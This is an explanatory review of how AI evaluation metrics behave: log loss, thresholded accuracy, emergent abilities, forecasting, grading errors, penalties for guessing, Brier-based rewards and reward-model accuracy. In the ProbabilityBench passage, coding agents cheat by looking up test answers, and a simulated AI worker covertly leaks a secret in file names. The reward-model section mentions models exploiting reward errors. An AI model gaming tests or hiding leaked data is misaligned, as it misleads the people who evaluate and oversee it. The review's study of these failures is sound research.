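|---|---|---|---|
| Different labels | 385 | 83 | 85 |
| Same labels | never | 230 | 220 |
| Rare extreme errors | 680 | 770 | 6,500 |

In the last comparison, the one-in-a-million cases add the same amount to both models' expected log loss, but they cause about nine tenths of its variation. Raising every probability below 0.001 to 0.001 would reduce the number of cases needed from 6,500 to about 2,000, still three times as many as for accuracy.

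Log loss can also favour an overconfident model by luck. If an event has a true probability of 0.1%, a model that predicts 0.01% gets a better log loss than one that predicts 0.1% whenever the event doesn't occur in the test set. With 1,000 cases, that happens 37% of the time.

For language models, the cost of right-or-wrong grading depends on whether the grader can see the probability of each answer. Miller considers a test on which a model's probability of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Averaging these probabilities gives a variance of 1/12 per question, and rounding each to 0 or 1 raises it to 1/4, so the rounded score needs three times as many questions for the same precision. (The average probability estimates how often sampled answers are right. It isn't a proper score, for the same reason that absolute error isn't.)

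Detecting a 3-point difference between two such models takes 727 questions if their probabilities have a correlation of 0.5, as Miller assumes. Miller calculates 969 because he mistakenly uses 1/9 instead of 1/12 for the variance of the difference between the probabilities. Grading one sampled answer per question, instead of using the probabilities, would take about 3,600 questions.

### How a smooth improvement becomes a jump

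Thresholding can also make gradual progress look sudden. Suppose a two-class model improves so that the probability it assigns to the correct class rises from 0.45 to 0.55 in every case. Accuracy jumps from 0 to 100%, while log loss falls only from 0.80 to 0.60.

The jump is this sharp only because every case crosses the threshold together. If the probabilities for the correct class were spread evenly within 0.2 of their average, the same improvement would raise accuracy from 37.5% to 62.5%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes accuracy as the chance that an underlying continuous score exceeds a threshold. Accuracy therefore rises fastest when many cases are close to the threshold.

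Requiring several things to be right at once has a similar effect. If a model gets each token right with probability r, independently, it gets all L tokens of an answer right with probability r^L. Raising r from 0.80 to 0.95 raises exact-match accuracy from 33% to 77% on five-token answers, and from 1% to 36% on twenty-token answers.

When answers are longer, models must also be larger before accuracy visibly improves. According to *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026), if the loss on each part of an answer falls with model size N as N^(−α), reaching a given exact-match accuracy on k parts takes a model k^(1/α) times as large as reaching it on one part. With α = 0.5 and five parts, the model must be 25 times as large.

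### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022, researchers reported that large language models had "emergent abilities", which were absent in smaller models and appeared suddenly and unpredictably in larger ones. This worried people who work on AI safety, because a dangerous ability might appear without warning. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of the jumps came from the choice of metric.

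They first tested four models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When the answer had four or five digits, accuracy stayed near zero for the smaller models and then rose sharply. They rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. By that measure, performance improved smoothly with size.

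Some models appeared to have zero accuracy because the test had too few questions. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will usually score zero on a 200-question test. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examines BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that an earlier researcher had identified by hand appeared under one of two metrics, exact match or whether the model gave the correct option the highest probability. This is suggestive, but judging how strong the evidence is requires knowing what share of all BIG-Bench results used those two metrics, since popular metrics will account for more of any kind of result. In a more direct test with Google's LaMDA models, the Brier score improved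 gradually on tasks where multiple-choice accuracy jumped.

Finally, they created jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained networks of different sizes to compress and reconstruct small photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But the share of photographs with an error below a chosen cutoff rose abruptly. Networks that classified handwritten characters showed a similar jump when success required classifying several images in a row correctly.

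These experiments show that a metric can produce a jump, but not that it produced every reported jump. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged this, and they couldn't query several of the models with claimed emergent abilities, including PaLM and Chinchilla.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) gave the main counterexample. It tracked models during training on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, and on C-Eval, a similar test in Chinese. Accuracy stayed flat until the training loss fell below a certain level, then improved. The Brier score and the probability of the correct option began to improve at the same point, so thresholding alone can't explain the change.

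A continuous score doesn't necessarily improve steadily. If a model can't tell four options apart, it gives the correct one a probability of about 0.25, and its Brier score stays flat until it learns to distinguish them.

Later reviews take a middle position. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that some discontinuities remain under continuous metrics, for example when training runs that differ only in their random seed fall into two distinct groups. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the metric explains only some reported cases, because researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous metrics, the loss on individual examples, and models' internal representations.

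A jump in accuracy can matter in practice even if it comes entirely from the metric. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, so someone who needs correct sums gets little use from a model until its exact-match accuracy rises. That person mainly needs to know whether the rise could have been predicted.

### Where predictability is lost

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, took up that question for multiple-choice tests. They followed each score through the steps that lead to accuracy:

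1. The model gives the text of the correct answer a log-likelihood.
2. Exponentiating this gives a probability among all possible texts.
3. Dividing by the summed probability of the listed options gives a probability among those options.
4. The option with the highest probability becomes the model's answer, which is right or wrong.

"Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?" used five model families and twelve benchmarks to measure how closely the score on each question tracked training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the rank correlation exceeded 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the score was the log-likelihood of the correct answer. Converting log-likelihoods to probabilities didn't change this, because exponentiating preserves the order of the scores. After the probabilities were rescaled to sum to 1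 across the answer choices, the correlation exceeded 0.75 for only about 40% of questions. Converting to accuracy lowered the correlations further, while converting to the Brier score had little effect.

Much of the loss therefore happens before anyone scores the answer as right or wrong. It comes from how the model divides probability among the wrong options. If a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4 and spreads the other 0.6 evenly over three wrong ones, it answers correctly. If it puts the whole 0.6 on one wrong option, it answers incorrectly. The probability of the wrong options also tends to rise with computation, but it varied by several orders of magnitude for a given probability on the correct option.

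This qualifies the advice that many readers took from the 2023 paper. Replacing accuracy with the Brier score can smooth out a jump, but it can't restore the information lost when the wrong options enter the calculation. But the correlations are for single questions, so they don't directly show how hard it is to forecast average accuracy over a benchmark. Even if the score on each question switches from 0 to 1, the average can be smooth if the switches happen at different model sizes.

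### Benchmark noise under accuracy and continuous scores

Developers often compare training methods on small models and use the best one to train a large model. This works only if the benchmark ranks the small models in the same order as the large ones. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) studied 30 benchmarks in *Signal and Noise* to find what makes a benchmark reliable for this purpose.

One study defines noise as the standard deviation of a model's score over its last few training checkpoints, divided by the average score. Signal is the gap between the best and worst scores in a group of similar-sized models, also divided by the average. The signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with how often small and large models agreed on a ranking. Neither signal nor noise alone was a good predictor of this agreement.

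This measure of noise captures how much a score moves as training continues. Unlike the standard error, it doesn't capture how much the score would change with a different set of questions. Either can be large when the other is small. Heineman and colleagues give the example of BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, which has little statistical noise but large swings between checkpoints.

They then replaced each benchmark's usual metric, such as accuracy or exact match, with bits per byte. This is the negative log-likelihood of the correct answer, in bits, divided by the answer's length in bytes. In the table, agreement is the share of pairs of training datasets that models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters ranked in the same order, and forecast error is the relative error in predicting the score of a 13-billion-parameter model from smaller ones. Each cell gives the figure for the usual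 metric and then for bits per byte:

| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise ratio | Agreement | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva MATH | 1.9 → 88.6 | 51% → 90% | 11.9% → 1.9% |
| MBPP (programming) | 2.0 → 41.8 | 68% → 95% | 23.6% → 1.0% |
| MMLU | 9.8 → 35.9 | 89% → 92% | 4.3% → 0.4% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 4.2 → 8.8 | 73% → 73% | 0.5% → 1.3% |
| SQuAD (reading) | 23.8 → 29.0 | 60% → 62% | 7.6% → 27.8% |
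| Jeopardy (trivia) | 20.2 → 22.6 | 82% → 83% | 3.5% → 18.6% |

The gains were largest on maths and programming, where small models rarely produce a correct answer. On Minerva MATH, ranking training datasets by the usual metric was no better than chance. Bits per byte improved agreement on 90% of benchmarks and improved forecasts on 73%. Forecasts got much worse on SQuAD and Jeopardy, which already had high signal-to-noise ratios under the usual metric, so there was less noise to remove.

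Heineman and colleagues define agreement with the same metric for both sizes of model, so the 90% figure shows that small models' bits per byte predict large models' bits per byte, not that they predict large models' accuracy. Earlier work cited in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) partly addresses this limitation. In that work, likelihood-based scores from tiny models predicted how 1-billion-parameter models would rank, with 0.01% of the computation.

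Some developers now check signal and noise before choosing benchmarks, but their ratio is less useful. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), which covers Portuguese models, and *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026), which covers a Hindi model, divide a benchmark's mean score by its standard deviation over training. A model that guesses on a yes-or-no test stays near 50%, so the test can have a high ratio without measuring any progress. Both projects also checked whether scores rose during training, and the Hindi project dropped four noisy or uninformative benchmarks, including TruthfulQA.

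### When log-likelihood and accuracy disagree

A smooth score helps only if it measures something relevant to the task. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) show in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* that bits per byte can change greatly without any change in ability. They scored untrained models that gave every token the same probability and differed only in vocabulary size. On MMLU, bits per byte ranged from 4.34 to 10.00, while accuracy stayed at 22.95%.

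The explanation resembles the one in the 2024 paper. The loss on a correct answer is the loss from giving any of the listed options plus the loss from choosing the right one among them. Only the second part affects multiple-choice accuracy. For an untrained model with a vocabulary of about 39,000 tokens, the loss on the correct MMLU answer averaged about 135 bits, of which 95.5 came from giving any of the options and only 40 from choosing the right one.

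Bits per byte correlated only weakly with benchmark scores in trained models too. Across 85 models that differed mainly in their tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, the correlation was −0.30 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, −0.28 and −0.22 on two programming tests, and +0.02 on a grammar test. A useful measure would have a strongly negative correlation, because lower bits per byte are better. But the models' scores differed by only 1.2 to 2.4 times the noise between training runs, which would weaken any correlation. The problem is also likely to be smaller for models that share a tokenizer.

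Loss on general text also predicts reasoning ability poorly. Patel and colleagues ranked 18 reasoning models on six difficult benchmarks, and the rank correlation between loss on web text and accuracy averaged 0.36. They then ran each model on solutions from stronger models and recorded 80 statistics about how well it predicted the next token. A weighted combination of these statistics raised the correlation to 0.81 on benchmarks not used to fit the weights.

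When limited to one statistic, the method most often selected a form of accuracy that gave more weight to rare tokens. Accuracy here was the share of tokens for which the model's top prediction matched the solution. Thresholding did little harm because each solution provided up to 1,000 token predictions instead of one final answer.

### Forecasting accuracy from small models

Researchers usually forecast accuracy in two steps, as *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes. They first fit a curve that predicts a benchmark's loss from training computation, and then another, usually an S-shaped logistic function, that predicts accuracy from the loss. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that this is too rigid because one average loss can't determine accuracy on every task. It instead trains a network to predict accuracy from the probabilities of individual tokens and the model's past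 scores.

The second curve is hard to fit when every small model scores close to zero, because accuracy shows no trend to extrapolate. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) get around this by making the questions easier instead of changing the metric. They give the model part of a worked solution, such as the first 30%, or the whole solution with some words hidden, or they have a stronger model influence the choice of each token. Accuracy rises smoothly as the hints grow, even for models that fail without them, and more help has much the same effect as a larger model. They therefore fit one curve to both model size and amount of help, and use it to forecast the accuracy of a large model with no help.

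On GSM8K, the third method used models trained with at most 10²⁰ arithmetic operations to forecast the accuracy of a model trained with a thousand times as many. The forecast was within 3 percentage points of the large model's actual score of 25.9%. A standard curve fitted to the same small models was off by 13 points, and it was still off by 12 when fitted to models trained with up to a tenth of the large model's computation. Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

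These results show that researchers can predict some apparent jumps in accuracy without replacing accuracy with a continuous score. However, the method needs a worked solution or a stronger model, which may not exist for abilities that no current model has.

Hints also make similar models easier to rank, because they widen the gaps in accuracy while mostly keeping the models in the same order. Using hints and one attempt per problem, van Adrichem and colleagues ranked nearly equal models as well as they did using five attempts without hints.

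## Accuracy in tests of language models

A language model answers a test question with text, so the tester has to decide which answer the text gives, and whether it is right, before computing accuracy. On a multiple-choice test, the tester can skip the text and take the option with the highest probability as the answer, or let the model write a response and have a program extract the answer. A second language model often grades free-text answers.

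### How the grading program can change the result

In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested five small open-weight models on 500 four-option science questions from ARC-Challenge. Four of their prompts asked for an immediate answer. A fifth asked the model to reason step by step and give the letter on the last line. With that prompt, accuracy appeared to fall from an average of 79.6% to 14.2%.

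The fault was in their grading program, which marked a response correct only if the response, or its last non-empty line, began with the right letter. The models mostly began their responses with words such as "Let" or "Looking" and put the letter in the middle of a sentence. Karmakar and Chatterjee fixed the grading in two ways. First, they searched the existing text for phrases such as "the correct answer is B". Second, they added a short cue to the end of each response and had the model produce one more letter.

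| Model | Four direct prompts | Step by step, original grading | Phrase search | One more letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 75.1% | 9.8% | 71.2% | 73.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | 84.2% | 18.0% | 84.8% | 86.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.5% | 19.8% | 75.8% | 78.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 78.3% | 12.8% | 74.8% | 76.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 89.7% | 10.4% | 71.0% | 89.6% |
| Average | 79.6% | 14.2% | 75.5% | 80.8% |

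The two repairs raised average accuracy by 61 and 67 points and changed the ranking of the models. Qwen-2.5-7B came fourth with the original grading, last with the phrase search and first with the extra letter. It had often repeated itself until it reached the length limit, which caused errors in the phrase search. The phrase search changes only the grading, while the extra letter also requires the model to produce new output.

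Karmakar and Chatterjee describe this as a defect in their own software, so it shows how large such an error can be but doesn't establish how common such errors are. All five models scored below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing, which was a warning sign. A grading error that lowered scores by only ten points would be much harder to notice.

The same problem affects measures of confidence. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 5% to the letter B as its first token, 1% to the other three answer letters combined, and the remaining 94% to words such as "The". One common definition of confidence uses the probability among all tokens, which is 5% for B. Another uses the probability among only the four letters, which is 83%. Switching between the two definitions changed the expected calibration error by an average of 0.15 across 125 combinations of model, dataset and prompt. Part of that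 change arose because the software used one rule to identify the model's answer when computing confidence and another when computing correctness. With the same rule for both, the average change was 0.11.

Measured accuracy depends on the prompt as well as the grading. On two tests of single-sentence classification, moving the instruction away from the sentence lowered the accuracy of all five models by 6 to 47 percentage points. Llama-3.2-3B fell from 74.7% to 27.6% at sorting news stories into four topics, which is barely better than chance. The same change had no consistent effect on the two reasoning tests. Karmakar and Chatterjee suggest that models tend to continue a short sentence rather than classify it when the instruction isn't next to it, but they didn't test this.

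### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Even with perfect grading, accuracy gives no credit for "I don't know". If a model has probability p of being right, answering earns p points on average and abstaining earns zero, so answering is better whenever p is above zero. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares this to an exam where students lose nothing by bluffing.

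Suppose two models can each correctly answer 60 of 100 four-option questions and can do no better than chance on the other 40. If one abstains on those 40 and the other guesses, the first scores 60% and the second scores about 70%, with about 30 wrong answers. Even on a question about a stranger's birthday, where a guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining.

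Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give a real example from SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

OpenAI's o4-mini has higher accuracy than its GPT-5-mini, but it gave about 12 more wrong answers for every additional right one. GPT-5-mini answered fewer questions and was right on 43% of those it answered, compared with 21% for o4-mini.

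Developers choose training methods and models partly by their benchmark scores, so a method that replaces wrong answers with abstentions can appear to make a model worse. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that only one, WildBench, gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even under WildBench's grading instructions, "I don't know" could score 3 or 4 out of 10, while a fair answer with factual errors could score 5 or 6.

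Better models will not remove the problem entirely, because some questions have no answer that a model could learn. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under simplified assumptions, if a calibrated model has only been pretrained, its error rate on arbitrary facts is at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If a fifth of the birthdays in the data appear only once, at least about a fifth of the birthdays the model states should be wrong.

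### A penalty for wrong answers

The usual remedy, which is familiar from school exams, is to deduct points for wrong answers. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, a wrong one lose L points and an abstention earn nothing. Answering is then worth p − (1 − p)L on average, which is above zero when

p > L / (1 + L)

Penalties L of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points for a wrong answer give confidence thresholds for answering of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. These follow from the cost-share rule, since a wrong answer loses L points and withholding a right answer forgoes 1. Ordinary accuracy has no penalty for wrong answers, so its threshold is 0.

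An equivalent scheme gives 1 point for a correct answer, t points for an abstention and 0 points for a wrong answer. Answering then has a higher expected score than abstaining when p is above t. If t = L / (1 + L), subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t gives the first scheme, so the two schemes rank models in the same order.

A small penalty reverses the SimpleQA result. GPT-5-mini scores higher than o4-mini for any L above about 0.08. At L = 1, GPT-5-mini scores −0.05 and o4-mini −0.56, so both would have scored higher by never answering.

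### Stating the penalty in the question

A model can't apply the right threshold unless it is told the penalty. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose writing the grading rule into each question, which they call an open rubric. They tested the idea on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5.

They tested whether the scores would encourage a developer to adopt a simple method for reducing errors. The model answers each question twice, independently, and then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer; otherwise, it abstains. Each cell in the table shows the result without this consistency check, then with it. The shares of wrong answers can be calculated from the published scores at L = 0 and L = 1.

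| Model | Correct, no rule stated | Wrong, no rule stated | Score, rule stated, L = 0 | Score, rule stated, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

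Without a stated rule, the check removed between a third and two thirds of the wrong answers but lowered accuracy for all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the rule was stated, the check improved every score, including those at penalties of 3 and 9.

The gain of one or two points in the L = 0 column comes from giving the model a second attempt, not from abstaining. Abstaining makes no sense when errors carry no penalty, so Kalai and colleagues replaced the check with a step in which the model picked the better of its two answers.

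Stating the rule changed the results even without the check. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when the question included an instruction to make its best guess. Its original accuracy therefore reflected its tendency to guess as well as its knowledge. Before the rule was stated, Grok 4 was 12 points more accurate than Claude, but scoring the same answers with a penalty of 1 put Grok 4 5 points behind. Kalai and colleagues caution that this was not a controlled comparison of the models, because the tests used default settings and didn't equalise costs.

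Stating the rule didn't make the models cautious enough. Without the check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. They answered many questions on which their chance of being right was well below the stated threshold.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so tests without a stated rule are closer to ordinary use. A model could follow the rule in a test and still present guesses as facts when no penalty is mentioned. Their scoring also has only three categories, which leaves out hedged answers such as "I would guess 1912". A tester could instead set the penalty for each question according to how much harm a wrong answer would do, but that harm is hard to assess.

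### Six other ways to score a multiple-choice test

*Check The Scoreboard* (2026) compares plain accuracy with six scoring schemes from education research, using 31 language models and 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. Different prompts can reorder models even when the scoring stays the same, so it also measures the effect of small changes to the prompt. On ARC, the rank correlations with plain accuracy include:

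| Change | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Numbers instead of letters for the options | 0.98 |
| Options shuffled | 0.96 |
| Stated confidence of low, medium or high | 0.95 |
| Penalty for wrong answers | 0.94 |
| Instructions reworded | 0.93 |
| Brier score for stated probabilities | 0.86 |
| Repeated attempts until correct | 0.86 |
| Elimination of wrong options | 0.80 |

The penalty for wrong answers changed the ranking no more than rewording the instructions did. This seems to conflict with the SimpleQA results, but the penalty was much smaller. It was 1/(n − 1) for a question with n options, or 1/3 for four options, which gives a threshold of 1/4. The most probable of four options always has a probability of at least 1/4, so a calibrated model would never gain by abstaining. If a model never abstains and has accuracy a, its score is

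a − (1 − a)/3 = (4a − 1)/3

which ranks models exactly as accuracy does. GPT-5, for instance, had an accuracy of 0.98 on ARC, for which the formula gives 0.973, and its actual score was 0.970. The result shows that a penalty designed to cancel out random guessing barely changes the ranking. It says little about penalties of 3 or 9.

The scheme with three confidence levels is stricter. Low confidence earns 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, medium earns 2 or loses 2, and high earns 3 or loses 6. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected scores are p, 4p − 2 and 9p − 6, so a model should choose medium when p is between 2/3 and 0.8, and high when p is above 0.8. But most models chose high confidence for nearly every question on the easier benchmarks. A model that always does so scores an average of 9a − 6 per question, where a is its accuracy, so the scheme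 again ranks such models by accuracy.

For the Brier score, each model had to state a probability for every option. On ARC, Llama 3.1 70B had an accuracy of 88.5% but a Brier score of 0 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and GLM-4.6 had an accuracy of 96.6% but a Brier score of 0.48. To score 0, a model would have to be certain of a wrong option on every question. More likely, the grading program couldn't read the probabilities in the required format.

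These two models account for much of the change in ranking. Without them, the correlation for the Brier score, recomputed from the published ranks, rises from 0.86 to 0.91 on ARC and from 0.90 to 0.97 on MMLU. The correlation for reworded instructions on ARC stays at about 0.94. On ARC, asking for probabilities therefore still reorders the models slightly more than rewording the instructions does.

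Allowing repeated attempts may be more useful. The model is told when its answer is wrong and tries again, and it scores higher the fewer attempts it needs. Of the schemes tested, this one usually agreed best with the rankings on LLM Arena, a site where users vote for the response they prefer. But it costs more to run, because difficult questions can take many attempts.

### Adding a Brier term to the training reward

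Developers also use accuracy as a training target. They train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and the highly rewarded ones become more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so training, like testing, favours guessing rather than leaving a question unanswered.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence q along with its answer, and subtracted a Brier term from the reward:

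reward = y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected reward is

p − [(q − p)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (q − p)²

The second term is smallest when the stated confidence q equals p, the probability that the answer is right. The expected reward is then p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. Maximizing the reward therefore doesn't require trading accuracy for calibration.

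Neither the Brier term alone nor the correctness reward combined with log loss has this property. With the Brier term alone, a model can get a perfect reward by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence. With log loss added to the correctness reward, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while an answer certain to be wrong, stated with zero confidence, gets 0. The wrong answer has the higher expected reward whenever the best available answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

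Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, in two experiments. One used HotpotQA questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of those paragraphs. The other used maths problems.

| Training and test | Reward | Accuracy | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 |
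| HotpotQA | With Brier term | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Maths | Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Maths | With Brier term | 72.7% | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| HotpotQA, tested on six other datasets | Correctness only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, tested on six other datasets | With Brier term | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The Brier term made the stated confidence far more reliable with almost no loss of accuracy. On HotpotQA, the error rate, Brier score and calibration error of the model trained only for correctness were all 0.37. A model with the same error rate that stated 100% confidence in every answer would have the same scores. Asking the model trained only for correctness to reason about its uncertainty before stating a confidence reduced the calibration error only to 0.34.

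Much of the improvement comes from lowering the overall level of confidence. A model that is right 62% of the time and always states 62% confidence has a Brier score of 0.24, not far above the trained model's 0.21. The trained model does better because its confidence partly separates its right answers from its wrong ones. In 69% of pairs of one right and one wrong answer, it gave the right answer the higher confidence.

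A separate model trained to predict whether each answer was correct did about as well as the Brier reward on HotpotQA and slightly better on maths, though it requires running two large models. The Brier reward had a clearer advantage on the six other datasets, but its calibration error there was still high, at 0.21. Damani and colleagues also found that the model trained with the Brier reward sometimes stated high confidence in several contradictory answers to the same question.

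Stated confidence lets each user set their own threshold, but only if the probabilities are about right for the questions that person asks.

### Testing against known probabilities

A real question has only one outcome, so we can't tell from it whether 70% was the right probability. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using short case files written from simulations in which every true probability can be calculated. In one simulation, an AI worker leaks a secret letter half the time by hiding it at a fixed position in a file name. Otherwise, the letter at that position is random. Suppose an auditor knows that the secret is one of eight letters and sees one of the eight at that position. The chance of seeing that particular letter is 1/8 if the worker leaked the secret and 1/26 if not, so the probability of a leak is 26/34, or 76%.

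In a simulation of peer review, giving GPT-5.6 Luna 50 example cases with their outcomes made its probabilities worse. Its excess log loss, the amount by which its expected log loss exceeds that of the true probabilities, rose from 0.20 to 0.41. The same examples reduced the excess log loss of Jev, a model designed to output probabilities for decisions, from 0.25 to 0.20.

The simulations also have a known maximum for expected accuracy, which makes it possible to detect cheating. Dai and colleagues gave some coding agents access to the test answers, and the agents' programs often reached 100% accuracy by looking them up. When the same predictions were scored against the true probabilities instead of the recorded outcomes, their average accuracy was below the maximum.

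### Pairwise accuracy of reward models

Many of the qualities that people want in a chatbot's responses have no answer key. Developers therefore train a reward model, which gives each response a number, and then use that number as the reward in further training. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback. The reward model learns from pairs of responses in which a person has marked the better one, usually by fitting

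P(first response is better) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

where r₁ and r₂ are the two rewards. This is logistic regression on the difference between them.

The standard test of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the better response gets the higher reward. This is equivalent to applying a threshold of 0.5 to the predicted probability that the better response is preferred, and it ignores the size of the reward difference. A difference of 0.01 gives a probability of 50.2% and a difference of 5 gives 99.3%, but accuracy counts both as correct.

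*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the margins affect training. It studies reward variance, the variance of the rewards across responses that the language model is likely to write. This equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two such responses, so it measures the margins that accuracy ignores. Training favours responses with above-average rewards, so the model changes slowly if all the likely responses get nearly the same reward.

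*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that the time a language model needs to improve by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance of its rewards to the power −1/3. Making the variance a thousand times smaller therefore multiplies this minimum time by ten. A reward model can rank every pair of responses correctly and still give rewards whose variance is arbitrarily close to zero. One that ranks almost every pair wrongly can train a language model quickly, as long as it gives one good response a much higher reward than all the others.

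To test this, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with several reward models. An existing high-quality reward model stood in for human judgement. They also made a version of it that kept every ranking but squeezed the rewards together:

| Reward model | Accuracy on Pythia's own responses | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|
| Five trained reward models | 59% to 66% | 0.31 to 0.63 |
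| Stand-in for human judgement | 100% | 0.26 |
| Same rankings, squeezed rewards | 100% | 0.11 |

The squeezed version improved Pythia much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the training data, one of the less accurate models even worked better than the stand-in. After one pass, improvement correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's own responses. It correlated most strongly, at 0.94, with an average of variance and accuracy. These correlations come from only a few reward models, including the one built to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation with accuracy may not hold in general.

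A reward model's accuracy matters more as training continues. If the reward model is inaccurate, the true quality of the language model's outputs stops improving sooner and may fall, because the language model learns to exploit the errors. In a second experiment, with publicly available reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own reward but not in true quality, because it was inaccurate. The best reward model also differed between language models, so no single ranking of reward models holds for all language models.

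Margins don't matter in best-of-N sampling, where a language model writes N responses and the reward model picks one. Only the order of the rewards affects the choice, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal. Consistent with this, accuracy on the *RewardBench 2* (2025) benchmark strongly predicted how well reward models did in best-of-N sampling. Performance in reinforcement learning also depended on whether the reward model and the language model came from the same family.

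Other studies disagree about how well accuracy predicts the results of training. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained a language model with each of 17 reward models. Accuracy on one benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in the results, while accuracy on another explained more than 60%, so the choice of test pairs makes a large difference. In *R-Align* (2026), the correlations between accuracy and performance after training were only 0.22 to 0.38. But on one of its three benchmarks, all the reward models had accuracies between 73% and 76%, a narrow range that makes a strong correlation hard to find.

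Pairwise accuracy also counts every wrong ranking equally, although some do more harm than others. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that some errors help training. In their simplest case, training pushes a response up by its current probability multiplied by how far its reward exceeds the average. A mediocre response with a probability of 20% and a reward 0.1 above average gets a push of 0.02, while an excellent one with a probability of 0.1% and a reward 0.9 above average gets only 0.0009. Training can therefore get stuck on the mediocre response for a long time, and wrongly giving that response a low reward prevents this.

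An error on a response that the language model almost never writes hardly affects training. Shang and colleagues built versions of pairwise accuracy that weight each wrong ranking by its likely harm to training. These versions usually predicted the results of training better than plain accuracy did, though their predictions were sometimes still weak.
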